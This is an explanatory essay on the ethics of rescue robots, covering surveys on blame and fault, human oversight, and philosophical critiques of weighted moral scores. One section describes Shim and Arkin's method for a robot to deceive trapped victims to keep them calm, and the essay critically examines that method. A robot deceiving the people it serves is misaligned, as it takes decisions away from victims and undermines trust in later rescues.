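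About 19,000 visitors to the website of the Finnish broadcaster Yleisradio answered the survey, which asked only about a robot. On average, they rated the acceptability of saving the fisherman at 6.32 out of 7 and of saving the motorboaters at 2.94. When a motor fault had caused the crash instead, the averages were 4.93 and 5.10, so they found saving two people barely more acceptable than saving one. The visitors were not a random sample, and the survey always presented the version with drunk motorboaters first, which may have influenced answers to the second version.

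Three later experiments varied who was to blame. The robot was now an android, described as looking and thinking like a human.

| Who was at fault | Rescue that people preferred | Acceptability of the android making the other choice, compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| The two motorboaters | the fisherman | no clear difference in one experiment, 0.40 points lower in another |
| The fisherman | the two motorboaters | 0.69 and 0.76 points lower |
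| Everyone or nobody | the two motorboaters | 0.49 points lower |

When all three victims were equally innocent or equally at fault, people preferred to save two rather than one. Sundvall and colleagues take this as a sign that people want to protect the innocent more than to punish the guilty. Someone who mainly wanted to punish the guilty would have saved the one drunk fisherman and left the two drunk motorboaters in the water.

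In the pooled experiments, people judged robots more harshly than humans mainly for unpopular decisions. Approval for saving those at fault was 0.29 standard deviations lower for a robot than for a human (a standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread). For saving the innocent, the difference was only 0.06 and not significant. Whom the lifeguard saved mattered far more than whether it was a robot. In the drunk version of the web survey, ratings of the two rescues differed by 1.89 standard deviations.

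In the University of Helsinki's *Robots as rescuers are not allowed to make mistakes*, Sundvall suggests that people may find a human's bad decision understandable but see a robot's as a programming error. The experiments did not test this explanation.

### What innocence would be worth in a score

A designer who wanted a robot to follow these judgements could give an innocent victim a weight of 1 and a victim at fault a weight of x. Preferring one fisherman to two drunk motorboaters requires 1 > 2x, so x has to be below 0.5. The experiments did not include a choice between one innocent person and three or more at fault, so their results cannot show how far below 0.5 it should be.

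Such a weight would also affect other decisions. If x were 0.4 and a robot had a 60 per cent chance of saving a drunk driver and a 30 per cent chance of saving the passenger, the driver would score 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the passenger 0.30. The robot would go to the passenger, although it would probably fail. People who prefer to save the fisherman do not necessarily endorse this. They may think that innocence should decide between people the lifeguard is equally likely to save, but not that it makes up for a lower chance of success.

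The lifeguard in the story also saw the crash, so he or she knows who is to blame. A robot that finds three people in a smoky flat cannot tell who left the stove on, or whether that person was drunk, confused or a young child. If it guessed wrongly, it would lower an innocent person's chance of rescue.

Researchers now use similar dilemmas to test the AI models that may control robots. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses nine basic scenarios, which set many people against few, young against old, and higher against lower social status. In one, a hotel robot in a smoke-filled building can clear a path either for three guests in wheelchairs or for one in another corridor. The Finnish respondents cared most about who caused the emergency, which none of these three contrasts covers.

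### How the robot looks

Moral judgements of a robot may also depend on its appearance. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016) gave participants a dilemma in which a runaway train in a coal mine will kill four miners unless a repair worker intervenes in a way that kills one. The worker was a human, a robot or a stationary AI system. Participants saw a drawing of either a mechanical-looking robot or a humanoid one, with the same description.

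The table shows how much more blame participants gave for sacrificing the one miner than for letting the four die. A negative number means they gave more blame for doing nothing. The results for the first experiment come from participants who read a neutral description of the choice, and those for the third come from participants who saw a picture.

| Experiment | Participants in total | Human | Mechanical-looking robot |
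|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 633 | +20.1 | −7.4 |
| 2 | 941 | +18.1 | +13.4 |
| 3 | 423 | +17.7 | −5.1 |

People judged the humanoid robot much as they judged a human. In the first experiment, they blamed it 10.3 points more for acting than for doing nothing. Malle and colleagues conclude that people find it more acceptable for a robot to sacrifice one person to save several, but only if the robot looks like a machine.

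The evidence for this is fairly weak. The second and largest experiment did not replicate the result. In the first experiment, the direct comparison between the two robots was not significant. If appearance made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise about one time in nine. The difference between human and robot also disappeared in that experiment when the text emphasised the miner who would die.

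Sundvall and colleagues found that people judged an android more harshly for saving the motorboaters than for saving the fisherman, whether or not it was described as able to think for itself. They judged a floating drone this way only if the text described it as intelligent. People therefore treated the androids less like humans than they did the humanoid robot in the mine, but the studies differ in too many ways to show why.

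The results for mechanical-looking robots are more relevant to firefighting, since today's machines do not look human. Even a reliable effect of appearance would be a poor reason to change a robot's priorities, because how it looks does not change which victim has the stronger claim to help. The effect would be more useful for predicting how the public will react after an accident.

### What rescue workers worry about

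Rescue workers have mostly raised other issues. In *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue* (2017), Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues report on workshops they held with rescue workers as part of TRADR, a European research project on rescue robots. One expectation was that robots would replace people in the most dangerous and physically demanding missions. This would make the work safer, but medical staff who see a victim only through a robot may find it harder to judge injuries or give advice and support.

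Rescue crews can cause harm by misjudging what a robot can do. They may overestimate it, send it on a task it cannot do and give relatives false hope, or underestimate it and leave it unused. Robots also record victims' injuries and rescuers' stress. Harbers and colleagues think the benefits of collecting such information in an emergency largely outweigh the harms, provided it stays within professional rescue organisations and is used only for the rescue. They also note that a robot can frighten someone who is trapped, hurt and alone, even if it works perfectly.

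Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx (2024), in *Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services*, held three discussions with a total of 11 fire service staff. The discussions covered AI systems in general, including one that would monitor firefighters' stress at a fire and, in a more autonomous version, advise the commander on who was fit for duty. Participants feared becoming dependent on the technology and losing control over their own decisions, and they named no way in which AI would increase their autonomy.

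Participants also objected to choosing a team purely by an objective measure, because people need opportunities to learn and grow. A program that always sent in the most experienced crew might do best at every fire and still leave the service with too few experienced firefighters in ten years.

A sample of eleven people can show that a concern exists but not how common it is. Mioch and colleagues also wrote their scenarios to bring out conflicts between values, which may partly explain why nobody mentioned a gain in autonomy. Larger surveys would help. According to *First Responders’ Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness* (2025), many projects have involved firefighters from an early stage, but some have not.

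### What victims, danger and urgency leave out

A 2021 scoping review of the ethics of rescue robots found only six papers that met its criteria among 429 search results. Only two of the six drew on interviews or workshops with the people affected. The reviewers grouped the concerns into seven themes, and a score based on victims, danger and urgency covers very little of them.

| Theme | Example | Covered by the score? |
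|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | a search that starts in the city centre finds mostly students | no, because the score does not record who is found |
| False or excessive expectations | a crew relies on a robot that cannot climb the stairs | no |
| Labour replacement | a robot takes over a job that gave medics direct contact with victims | no |
| Privacy | a camera records injured people in their homes | no |
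| Responsibility | nobody knows who must answer for a decision the robot learned to make | no |
| Safety | a robot hits a victim or terrifies one | partly: danger can include a collision, but usually not fear |
| Trust | rescuers cannot predict what the robot will do next | no |

Fairness came up most often, in four of the six papers. It also most clearly belongs in the choice of where to search, since one route can be fairer than another. Routes can also differ in safety, and sometimes in privacy, for example when a robot can reach a victim through either a corridor or somebody's bedroom.

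The other themes mostly concern whether and how a fire service should use the robot at all. If nobody has decided who is responsible for the robot, for example, that is equally true in every corridor. Giving such themes a weight would change every corridor's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. These concerns need training, contracts and clear lines of command.

### A robot that deceives victims to calm them

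A robot that talks to victims also has to decide how honest to be, though honesty is not among the seven themes. Panic can put victims in more danger, and human rescuers sometimes hide how serious an injury is. Shim and Arkin (2015), in *The Benefits of Robot Deception in Search and Rescue*, therefore designed a method for a robot to choose between truthful and deceptive behaviour for the victim's benefit.

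The robot describes a situation by six features, each with a weight: breathing (1), pulse (1), heartbeat (1), the victim's emotion (2), room temperature (2) and gas (1). It also has a memory of earlier cases, each with an action and an expert's rating of how much the action helped, from −3 to +3. An action combines words, gestures, facial expression and distance from the victim. The robot then proceeds as follows:

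1. It compares the present situation with every stored case.
2. It takes the most similar cases and drops those in which the action did not help.
3. If several remain, it picks one at random, with better-rated actions more likely. An action rated +2 is twice as likely as one rated +1.
4. It checks whether a fixed rule requires a different action.
5. After it has acted, an expert rates how the victim's condition changed, and the robot updates its memory.

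In the paper's example, the victim is afraid and has normal breathing but an abnormal pulse and heartbeat. The temperature and gas readings count as safe. One stored case matches on everything except pulse and heartbeat, so its similarity is

(1 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 8 = 0.75.

The robot first selects the deceptive action in that case because it has a rating of +2. But a fixed rule requires the truth when the victim is in an extreme condition, which here means that at least two of the three vital signs are abnormal, so the robot tells the truth. Another rule requires the truth when the surroundings are very dangerous.

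The second rule makes sense because people who have to escape need to know what they are escaping from. The first is less convincing as written. Pulse and heartbeat normally have the same rate, and the robot treats both as abnormal outside roughly 60 to 100 beats per minute. It would count two abnormal signs in a healthy person whose heart is racing at 110 from fear. The robot would class many of the frightened people it was supposed to calm as extreme cases and tell them the truth.

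The example is also odd because its deceptive actions seem unlikely to reassure anyone. The surroundings count as safe, so the truthful action is already positive, and the deceptive alternatives replace it with negative or blank body language.

Shim and Arkin published the method while still preparing experiments with people, and the ratings in the initial memory are experts' predictions. The paper shows how a robot could choose to deceive, but it doesn't show that deception would help.

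There is still a serious argument for letting a robot lie to victims. If a trapped woman asks whether her leg is badly hurt, and the truth would make her struggle and bleed faster, a lie may save her life, and she might well approve of it afterwards. Human rescuers who lie for a victim's sake seem kind, and it would be strange to forbid a robot to do the same just because it is a robot.

But a lie also takes a decision away from the victim. Someone who believes that an injury is minor may try to walk on it, or may miss what could be their last chance to leave a message for a child. The robot also needs people to believe it. If people learn that rescue robots lie to keep victims calm, the next victim may doubt a robot that says the left-hand exit is safe. The expert's rating covers only the present victim, so it cannot include this harm to later victims.

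The rating also gives honesty no value of its own. If the truth is rated +1 and a lie +2, the robot is more likely to lie. Subtracting 1.5 points for any lie would lower this one to 0.5, below the truth, but a lie rated +3 would still be above it at 1.5. A hard constraint would exclude every lie, even one that stopped somebody from running into a fire. The principle of double effect would also forbid a calming lie, as it forbade the care robot's lie to the old man.

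In many cases, it is better for the robot to reassure the victim with selected truths than to lie or recite the injuries. It can say, if true, that a crew is on its way and that pressing on the wound will help. Any test of deception should compare lying with this kind of reassurance, because a lie that works no better is unnecessary.

### Should a majority set the weights?

Public opinion and professional norms conflict most clearly over fault. Under the World Medical Association's statement on medical ethics in disasters, doctors who must choose between patients may use only medical criteria. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded soldier before another, even when one of them is an enemy. A doctor may not make a drunk driver wait longer for treatment because the driver caused the crash.

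In the lifeguard story, all three people are about to drown, so their needs are the same. A rescuer who ignored fault would have good reason to save the other two people rather than the fisherman alone. Most of the Finnish respondents would consider that choice wrong.

One reason to follow the public's views is that the robot will be making decisions about their lives. Fire services also act on the public's behalf, and people may reject a robot whose decisions appal them. Professional norms do not answer every question. Triage rules were written for patients who have already been found, so they do not cover decisions that affect who is found. For example, the simulated drone in Oxford could reach more older people by finding slightly fewer people overall, and nobody needs medical training to have a view on whether it should.

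Professional norms have the advantage that people with experience of real emergencies developed them and have to apply them to everyone, including people the public dislikes. They are also practical, because a crew can assess breathing and bleeding in seconds, while investigators may need weeks to find out who caused a fire.

Survey answers can also reflect biases that few people would defend. In one of the lifeguard experiments, where a single motorboater was at fault, people's approval of saving the fisherman was 0.43 points higher when the motorboater seemed rich than when he seemed poor. A robot fitted to those ratings would learn to count wealth against a victim. The hospital triage study showed that people also don't always follow the values they state.

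Professional norms should therefore determine which facts a robot may use, and they should exclude a victim's fault or wealth. Within those limits, the public has a good claim to influence the trade-offs, such as how many fewer people a search may find in order to reach those most at risk.

Researchers would also learn more if they asked about policies as well as single cases. A person who wants the lifeguard to save the fisherman might still oppose making ambulance crews find out who caused a crash before deciding whom to treat. If most people held both views, the public and the medical profession would disagree much less than the lifeguard experiments suggest.

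## Does a weighted sum reduce ethics to arithmetic?

Surveys and professional norms can help designers choose weights, but a robot that adds up weighted features also relies on assumptions that no choice of weights can change. The objection that this reduces ethics to arithmetic is weak if it only means that numbers are cold or imprecise, since rescuers already count people and minutes. In its strongest form, the objection is that a robot acting on a weighted sum treats morality as though:

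- each fact makes the same difference whatever else is true;
- it always counts in the same direction;
- enough of any value can make up for the loss of any other, at a fixed rate;
- harms to different people combine into one total;
- the average opinion is correct, if the weights come from a survey.

If one of these assumptions is false, better weights will not repair the score.

Philosophers have a similar model of what people ought to do. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* describes it as the view that a person ought to do something exactly when the total weight of the reasons for it exceeds the total weight of the reasons against it. The model is simple, and it matches the feeling that considerations pull in different directions.

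The objections matter most for a score that picks an action, such as the four-legged robot's score for destinations, because an error can send the robot to the wrong place. The Rotterdam formulas only determined whether the robot or an operator decided, not which option was right. An error in such a score may disturb an operator needlessly or leave a grave decision to the robot.

### Facts that work together

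In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) criticised a common way of arguing in ethics. In one example, by the philosopher James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath, while Jones finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels considered the two men equally bad and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan replied that this conclusion assumes the effects of moral factors add up, so that a factor that matters in one case makes a difference in every case. But killing might seem far worse than letting die in another pair of cases, and by the same reasoning it would be both worse and no worse than letting die. Kagan also asked why the effects should add rather than, for example, multiply.

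Danger and victims illustrate the problem. Suppose people rate how grave a decision about a room is, on a scale from 0 to 6:

| | No fire | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody inside | 0 | 1 |
| One victim inside | 2 | 6 |

Fire adds 1 point to the empty room and 4 points to the occupied one, but a plain weighted sum has to add the same amount to both. The best-fitting sum predicts −0.75 without fire and 1.75 with fire for the empty room, and 2.75 and 5.25 for the occupied one. Its prediction for the gravest case, the occupied room with fire, is too low.

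An interaction term solves this. The formula

M = (2 × victim) + (1 × fire) + (3 × victim × fire)

matches all four ratings. But such terms need data. Four yes-or-no features need only four weights in a plain sum, but 15 if every combination gets its own term. Ten features need 1,023. Some combinations, such as a fire, a gas leak and a trapped child, will be rare in any data. The formula also becomes harder to explain, because fire no longer has a single exchange rate with other features. A chart of each feature's contribution would have to divide the three joint points between the fire and the victim by some convention.

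Some sensible rules defeat a plain sum completely. Suppose a robot should call its operator when exactly one of its two cameras detects a person, because one of the cameras must then be wrong. Let b be the score when neither camera detects anyone, w₁ and w₂ the weights of the two detections, and t the threshold for calling. The robot needs

b + w₁ > t and b + w₂ > t, so that it calls after one detection;

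b ≤ t and b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so that it does not call after none or two.

Adding the first pair gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Adding the second pair gives 2b + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 2t. These cannot both be true, so no weights work. Keeling gives a similar proof for a bomb that explodes only when its two switches are in opposite positions. An interaction term solves this case too.

Keeling's main argument uses simpler cases, in which some actions require two reasons together and others require only one of the two. For example, a robot should ask for a firefighter only if someone is inside and the floor will hold, but it should warn the crew if it detects either gas or a sagging roof. Keeling proves that the additive model cannot handle both kinds of case with one rule for comparing the reasons for and against an action.

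Engineers can avoid this by giving each decision its own threshold. If every feature has a weight of 1, the robot asks for a firefighter above 1.5 points and warns the crew above 0.5. Keeling objects to the equivalent adjustment in ethical theory because it acts like an extra reason that nobody considers when deliberating, and the theory has to explain why it differs between cases. A robot's thresholds differ because its designers set them that way. That is acceptable in engineering, but it leaves part of the moral judgement outside the sum.

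Schwarz defends addition in *Is value additive?*, arguing that a thing's overall value is always the sum of the values of its features, provided that one starts from features that have value in themselves, such as freedom from pain. Even if this is right, it does not justify adding victims to danger, because a fire matters only for what it does to people. If there is a 0.5 chance that someone is in a room and a 0.8 chance that the fire would kill them, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the room is empty, the same fire kills nobody. The robot therefore has to multiply the two probabilities for each room, though it may then add the expected deaths across rooms.

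Kagan's objection therefore succeeds against a plain sum of measured features, whether or not ultimate values are additive. It is weaker against an allocation score, because the errors in the example are all 0.75 points, and an error of that size changes who decides only when the prediction is close to the threshold.

### Facts that change direction

A fact may also count in favour of an action in one case and against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a remark being funny, which can be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all. The view that reasons vary in this way, called holism about reasons, is the basis of the most prominent argument for moral particularism, which denies that morality is best understood through principles.

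A shout from a dark room is normally a reason for a rescue robot to go there, because it suggests that somebody is inside. But if the robot has already located two victims, one shouting and one silent, the shout is a reason to go to the silent one first, since anyone who can shout can breathe. A fixed positive weight for shouting would wrongly send the robot to the shouting victim first.

An interaction term can reverse the direction of a feature's effect. With (2 × shout) − (3 × shout × everyone located), a shout adds 2 points while the robot is still looking for people and subtracts 1 point afterwards. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, distinguishes two ways to understand such cases. G. E. Moore's older view is that each part keeps its own value and the combination contributes something extra, while Dancy's view is that the value of the part itself changes. The formula fits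 both views, so its success does not settle which is right.

Foreseeing all the contexts is harder. The shout might come from a television, from a firefighter giving orders, or from someone warning that the floor is about to collapse. Some particularists hold that no finite set of principles can explain every moral truth, and a designer with a finite list of terms has good reason to worry about this.

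However, holism only requires that every reason could have a different force or direction in some possible case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reason could still have the same force and direction in every actual case. A robot for burning buildings does not have to work in every possible world, so to show that one of its weights is wrong, a critic needs an example that could arise in a building, such as the shout.

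*Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (Cullity, 2002) describes a moderate position, weak particularism, which holds that some considerations can count for an option in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. This seems right for rescue. Heat, noise and distance can easily switch between counting for and against an option because they matter only as evidence or causes of something else. It is much harder to think of a rescue in which an innocent person's death counts in favour of an option. The objection is therefore strong against giving each sensor reading a fixed positive or negative sign, but weak against counting deaths.

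The philosopher W. D. Ross held that certain duties always count in the same direction, but that no general rule determines which takes priority when they conflict. A robot built on this view could list the considerations for and against an action and leave the weighing to an officer.

An allocation score has the same problem. If the robot classifies a warning shout as an ordinary sign of life, the score may be too low for it to call the operator. A separate check for readings unlike those in the training data would help, because it would not depend on the score.

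### Values without a common scale

The replies so far depend on the assumption that one scale can measure everything that matters. Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang are among the philosophers who question this. Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Chang argues that such options may still be comparable because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

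Suppose a robot can reach only one of two people. Without help, the woman will lose her sight and the man will lose both hands. Many people who think neither rescue is better would remain undecided even if going to the woman also spared her a minor burn. They therefore do not think the two rescues are exactly equal, because then any small benefit would decide the matter. A sum cannot represent this attitude. If both rescues score 50 and avoiding the burn is worth 0.1, the woman's rescue scores higher, at 50.1 to 50.

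A single choice doesn't establish an exchange rate between values, although the usual reply is that every choice implies one. On that view, a robot that goes to the woman acts as though her sight matters more than the man's hands. But the choice shows only which way the robot went. To reveal a scale, a whole set of choices would have to fit the same numbers, and some sets can't. Suppose an officer would toss a coin between the two rescues, and would still toss it if the woman's rescue also spared her the burn, even though the officer prefers that she be spared. If tossing a coin means that two options have equal value, the woman's rescue must be worth the same as the man's with or without the extra benefit, yet worth more with it. No numbers satisfy this, so choices can be evidence against a scale. The exchange rates in a robot's program describe how the program works and don't establish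 how the values compare.

A designer can replace exact weights with ranges. In the earlier example of two corridors, the robot preferred the clear corridor when the weight for signs of a victim was below 4, and the corridor with the faint sign of a person when it was above 4. If any weight from 3 to 5 seems reasonable, the robot has no clear answer and can ask its operator. Keeling calls a rule restrictive if every weight in the range must agree, and permissive if a single weight is enough. Ranges do not solve the problem of actions that need both reasons or just one, because each rule handles only one of those two kinds.

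The objection does show that exact weights can suggest more precision than the values have. Ranges are a reasonable response. An operator has no hidden scale for comparing the values either, but the robot asks one because a person can make the decision and answer for it. Allocation scores largely avoid the problem because they predict only how grave people find a decision and don't compare the options.

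### Five people or one

Even when the harms are of the same kind, adding them across people is controversial. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines owning a drug that can save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. If he had no special ties to any of them, he would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He takes the same view of a choice between fifty people and one, writing, "I would flip a coin even in such a case".

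When someone claims that five deaths are worse than one, Taurek asks for whom they are worse. Each of the five loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as great. If a fire threatened five objects in one room and one equally valuable object in another, he would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But people matter to him because of what they themselves stand to lose. A robot that scores rooms by the number of victims treats people the way Taurek treats the objects.

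Suppose the robot has time to search only one of two corridors, with one person in the first and five in the second. The table includes a compromise, a lottery weighted by the size of each group:

| Rule | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 17% | 83% | 4.3 |

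Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejects Taurek's arguments. In one of them, Taurek argues that the single person, David, could rightly keep the drug for himself if it were his, so anyone else may also give it to him. Parfit replies that David may only have a permission to save himself, which others do not share. This reply is especially strong for a rescue robot, which has no life of its own to put first and no friends among the victims.

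Parfit also defends adding up harms. Most people understand the idea that fifty headaches in one person's life could involve more suffering than one migraine. If fifty people have one such headache each, there is about as much suffering as if one person had all fifty. Such comparisons are rough, but this does not make them meaningless. Parfit writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," so saving the larger group need not show less concern for David.

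T. M. Scanlon tries to reach the same conclusion without adding up people's claims. His theory requires principles that can be justified to each person separately, and it excludes appeals to the combined claims of several people, as Otsuka explains in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*. Suppose Alan and Bob are in danger and a rescuer can save only one. Their claims balance, so the rescuer may save either. If the rescuer could save Christine along with Bob, Scanlon argues that her claim should at least break the tie, because otherwise the rescuer would decide exactly as if she were not there.

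Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, answers that Christine does make a difference on Taurek's view, because the rescuer may now save her and must do so if he saves Bob. Doggett is right that this is a difference, so Scanlon needs the further premise that an extra person must be able to change which group the rescuer saves. That premise is still plausible, because it would be hard to tell Christine that her danger had no bearing on which group the robot saved.

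Scanlon also rejects the weighted lottery, because he thinks the rescuer has already taken the single person's claim fully into account. But some who think numbers count would still leave certain choices to chance. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests that a coin toss may be right between groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, where giving everyone an equal chance may matter more than one additional life.

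The tie-breaking argument matches people who face equal harms, so it does not imply that many small harms can outweigh a death. A weighted sum does imply this. If a death has a weight of 1,000 and a minor burn has a weight of 1, preventing 1,001 minor burns scores higher than saving a life. Raising the weight for a death only raises the number of burns required. Parfit points out that one can reject such trade-offs and still count equal harms, because the urgency of people's claims need not match the badness of the total outcome. A designer could follow this by leaving minor injuries out of the score whenever a life is at stake.

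Taurek himself allows numbers to matter for publicly owned rescue equipment. He imagines a Coast Guard captain who can sail first to many people at the north end of a volcanic island or to a few at the south end. The captain may have a duty to go north, but Taurek would base it on a policy that everyone could have accepted beforehand. If one of six people will be stranded alone and the other five together, and nobody knows who will be alone, each has a 5 in 6 chance of survival under a policy of saving the larger group and a 1 in 2 chance under a coin toss, so each has a selfish reason to prefer saving the larger group.

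This justification fails when people know in advance that they live in the south. They would pay for a ship that would usually help others first, so Taurek thinks they could reasonably demand a fairer policy or a lower contribution. Parfit would rather have the others pay the southerners' share than toss a coin to decide whom to save. Lower taxes would be poor compensation for residents whom a search from the city centre is likely to miss, and a second robot stationed near them would be better.

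Counting lives is therefore easy to defend when everyone has a similar chance of benefiting, and harder when the same people always lose. None of this applies directly to an allocation score, which is not used to choose whom to save. The Rotterdam formula in which several victims count for barely more than one may be a poor measure of how grave people find a decision, but using it does not mean abandoning the larger group.

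### Average opinion and what is right

A survey shows what people think is right or serious, and they can be mistaken. Suppose nearly everyone thinks flames are the main danger in a fire and underrates smoke. A formula fitted to their answers would accurately predict that they care less about a smoky room than a burning one, but a robot that used it to choose which room to search might leave someone to suffocate.

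Averaging reduces random error. If each rater's random error is typically about 1.5 points, the average of 54 independent ratings has a typical error of 1.5/√54, or about 0.2 points. But if all the raters share a bias of 1 point, the average has it too, however many people answer. Opinion is therefore useful evidence mainly when people's mistakes don't have a common cause.

The objection is therefore serious for a score that picks an action, because the designer needs some reason to believe the majority is right. It is much weaker for an allocation score that predicts when people would want a human to decide, because people's opinion is close to what the score is meant to measure.

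Even for that purpose, an average can hide strong disagreement among the raters. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson recommend keeping humans involved when people disagree about the ethics. A robot could do this by calling its operator when the ratings for similar situations vary widely, as well as when their average is high.

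### Rewriting a moral theory as a ranking

Defenders of scores also make the more general reply that many moral theories that seem to have nothing to do with maximising can be rewritten as instructions to choose the highest-ranked option, which philosophers call consequentializing. For example, a rule never to push anyone off a bridge becomes a ranking that places every outcome where the robot pushes someone below every outcome where it doesn't. If the rule also forbids pushing one person to stop another robot from pushing two, the ranking must count this robot's pushes as worse than the other robot's.

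Philosophers disagree about whether such a translation reveals something important about the original theory or only changes the notation. Either way, it does not show that a fixed sum over a few features is enough, because a ranking can be much more complicated than a sum. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 situations and 65,536 possible rules for when to act. A weighted sum with a threshold can express only 1,882 of these rules, fewer than 3 per cent. Most of the others are absurd, but some are sensible, such as calling the operator when two cameras disagree.

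A designer could turn any ranking of situations into a sum by giving every possible situation its own feature, weighted by that situation's value. Only one feature would equal 1 at a time, so the sum would work as a lookup table. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) discusses the suspicion that additivity is mere "bookkeeping", since it may be possible to choose values for the parts that add up to any desired total. It concludes that additivity makes a real difference only when the parts can exist independently. The designer's features do not meet this condition, because each is a complete situation and no two can occur together.

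Such a table would not explain much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that a complete function from facts to moral verdicts does not count as a moral principle, partly because it includes irrelevant details and does not explain why an action is right. The table would also be useless in any situation its designers had not listed.

Strict priorities are easier to imitate with a weighted sum. If a robot's lower values can never total more than 99 points, a top value with a weight of 100 always outweighs them. But this only works within known limits, and it hides a ranking or hard constraint that the designer could have stated explicitly.

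### Rules of thumb and written weights

A better defence of weighted sums is that one can help a robot choose well in most of the buildings it enters, even if it is wrong as a theory of ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes standards, which explain why actions are right or wrong, from guides, which help people to act, and a weighted sum only has to be a guide. For an investor, "buy low and sell high" is a standard of success but nearly useless advice, while keeping a diversified portfolio is a useful guide.

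A weighted sum used as a guide still needs evidence that it works, and so far that evidence comes from simulations. The philosophical objections help to show where the sum is likely to fail, so tests of a robot's score should include cases where danger and victims interact, where a signal changes its meaning, and where many minor injuries are weighed against one life.

Another advantage of written weights is that other people can inspect them, unlike an experienced officer's unspoken judgement. Suppose one officer would accept twice as much risk to a crew as another would to save a victim. They may not know this until they disagree at a fire. If their service has to write down a weight, they can argue about it beforehand and try it on invented cases, and residents and firefighters can object to it too.

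Written weights are a good way to expose and discuss trade-offs before a mission, but they can still be wrong or incomplete. Someone checking a list of six weights may argue about all of them without noticing that none concerns a victim's wishes. An officer can respond to those wishes even if nobody has written them down, and can explain why they mattered. The reason for setting a weight at 3 can't be read from the number. Written weights therefore don't replace someone who can notice what the list leaves out.

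### Whether to build artificial moral agents at all

Some critics doubt that engineers should try to give robots moral reasoning at all. In a 2018 paper, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined six reasons for building artificial moral agents: that they are inevitable, that they will prevent harm, that the public needs to trust robots, that they will prevent immoral use, that they will reason better than humans, and that building them will teach people about morality. They found these reasons inadequate and argued that commercial development should wait until machine ethicists give better ones.

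Their critique distinguishes between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. For example, the software Corti advises a human on the risk that a caller is having a heart attack, but the human makes the decision. Similarly, a remote-controlled robot that carries a hose into a burning building is in a morally charged situation, but it needs no moral reasoning while a person decides where it goes.

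Poulsen and colleagues, a group of machine ethicists and commentators, replied to the critique but disagreed with each other about the reasons. Adam Poulsen denies that artificial moral agents are inevitable but argues that a shortage of carers will make them necessary in healthcare. He would let them make ethical decisions only in limited, predetermined situations, and would exclude surgical robots because a moral decision that interrupted an operation could harm the patient. The Andersons argue that autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically are inevitable. They hold the people who design and build these machines, not the machines, responsible for bad behaviour.

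Fabio Fossa's reply is the most relevant to rescue. He argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, handing it to an autonomous machine also hands over a moral role. Choosing which room to search first is such a task. A robot that always goes to the nearest room has taken over part of that role, even though its program contains no ethics. Removing the moral score would leave the choice with the robot and make the choice less visible. To avoid delegating the choice, the fire service would have to keep a person in charge of the search.

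Ben Byford argues that in many areas, such as self-driving cars, humans cannot react fast enough to take over. This is less convincing for rescue robots, because an operator often has seconds or minutes to choose between two rooms. A stronger reason for rescue robots to make their own decisions is that a robot deep inside a building may lose contact with its operator and must then do something, even if it only stops.

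The critics' distinction also shows that an allocation score gives a robot more authority than it seems to. Corti leaves every decision to a human, whereas the simulated firefighting robots decided for themselves whenever the score was below the threshold. A robot that used its score only to draw attention to grave decisions, and left every decision to the operator, would be closer to Corti, but it would lose much of the saving in operator time that makes autonomy attractive.

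On current evidence, public trust is a weak reason to give rescue robots more moral independence. In the experiment with two simulated robots, participants had more moral trust in the one that passed more decisions to them. The scientific reason, to learn whether computers can model moral behaviour, is easier to accept. Alan Winfield, whose laboratory robots kept others away from a hole, defends this research but remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world. Critics of commercial products can accept such experiments without agreeing that a fire service should buy the resulting robots.

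The Andersons' condition is that humans stay involved where the ethics is disputed. Philosophers still disagree about how to choose between one victim and a larger group, so the condition would keep a person in charge of that choice. If the robot loses contact just as it has to choose, it still needs a default, which the fire service can set before the mission and explain to the crew.
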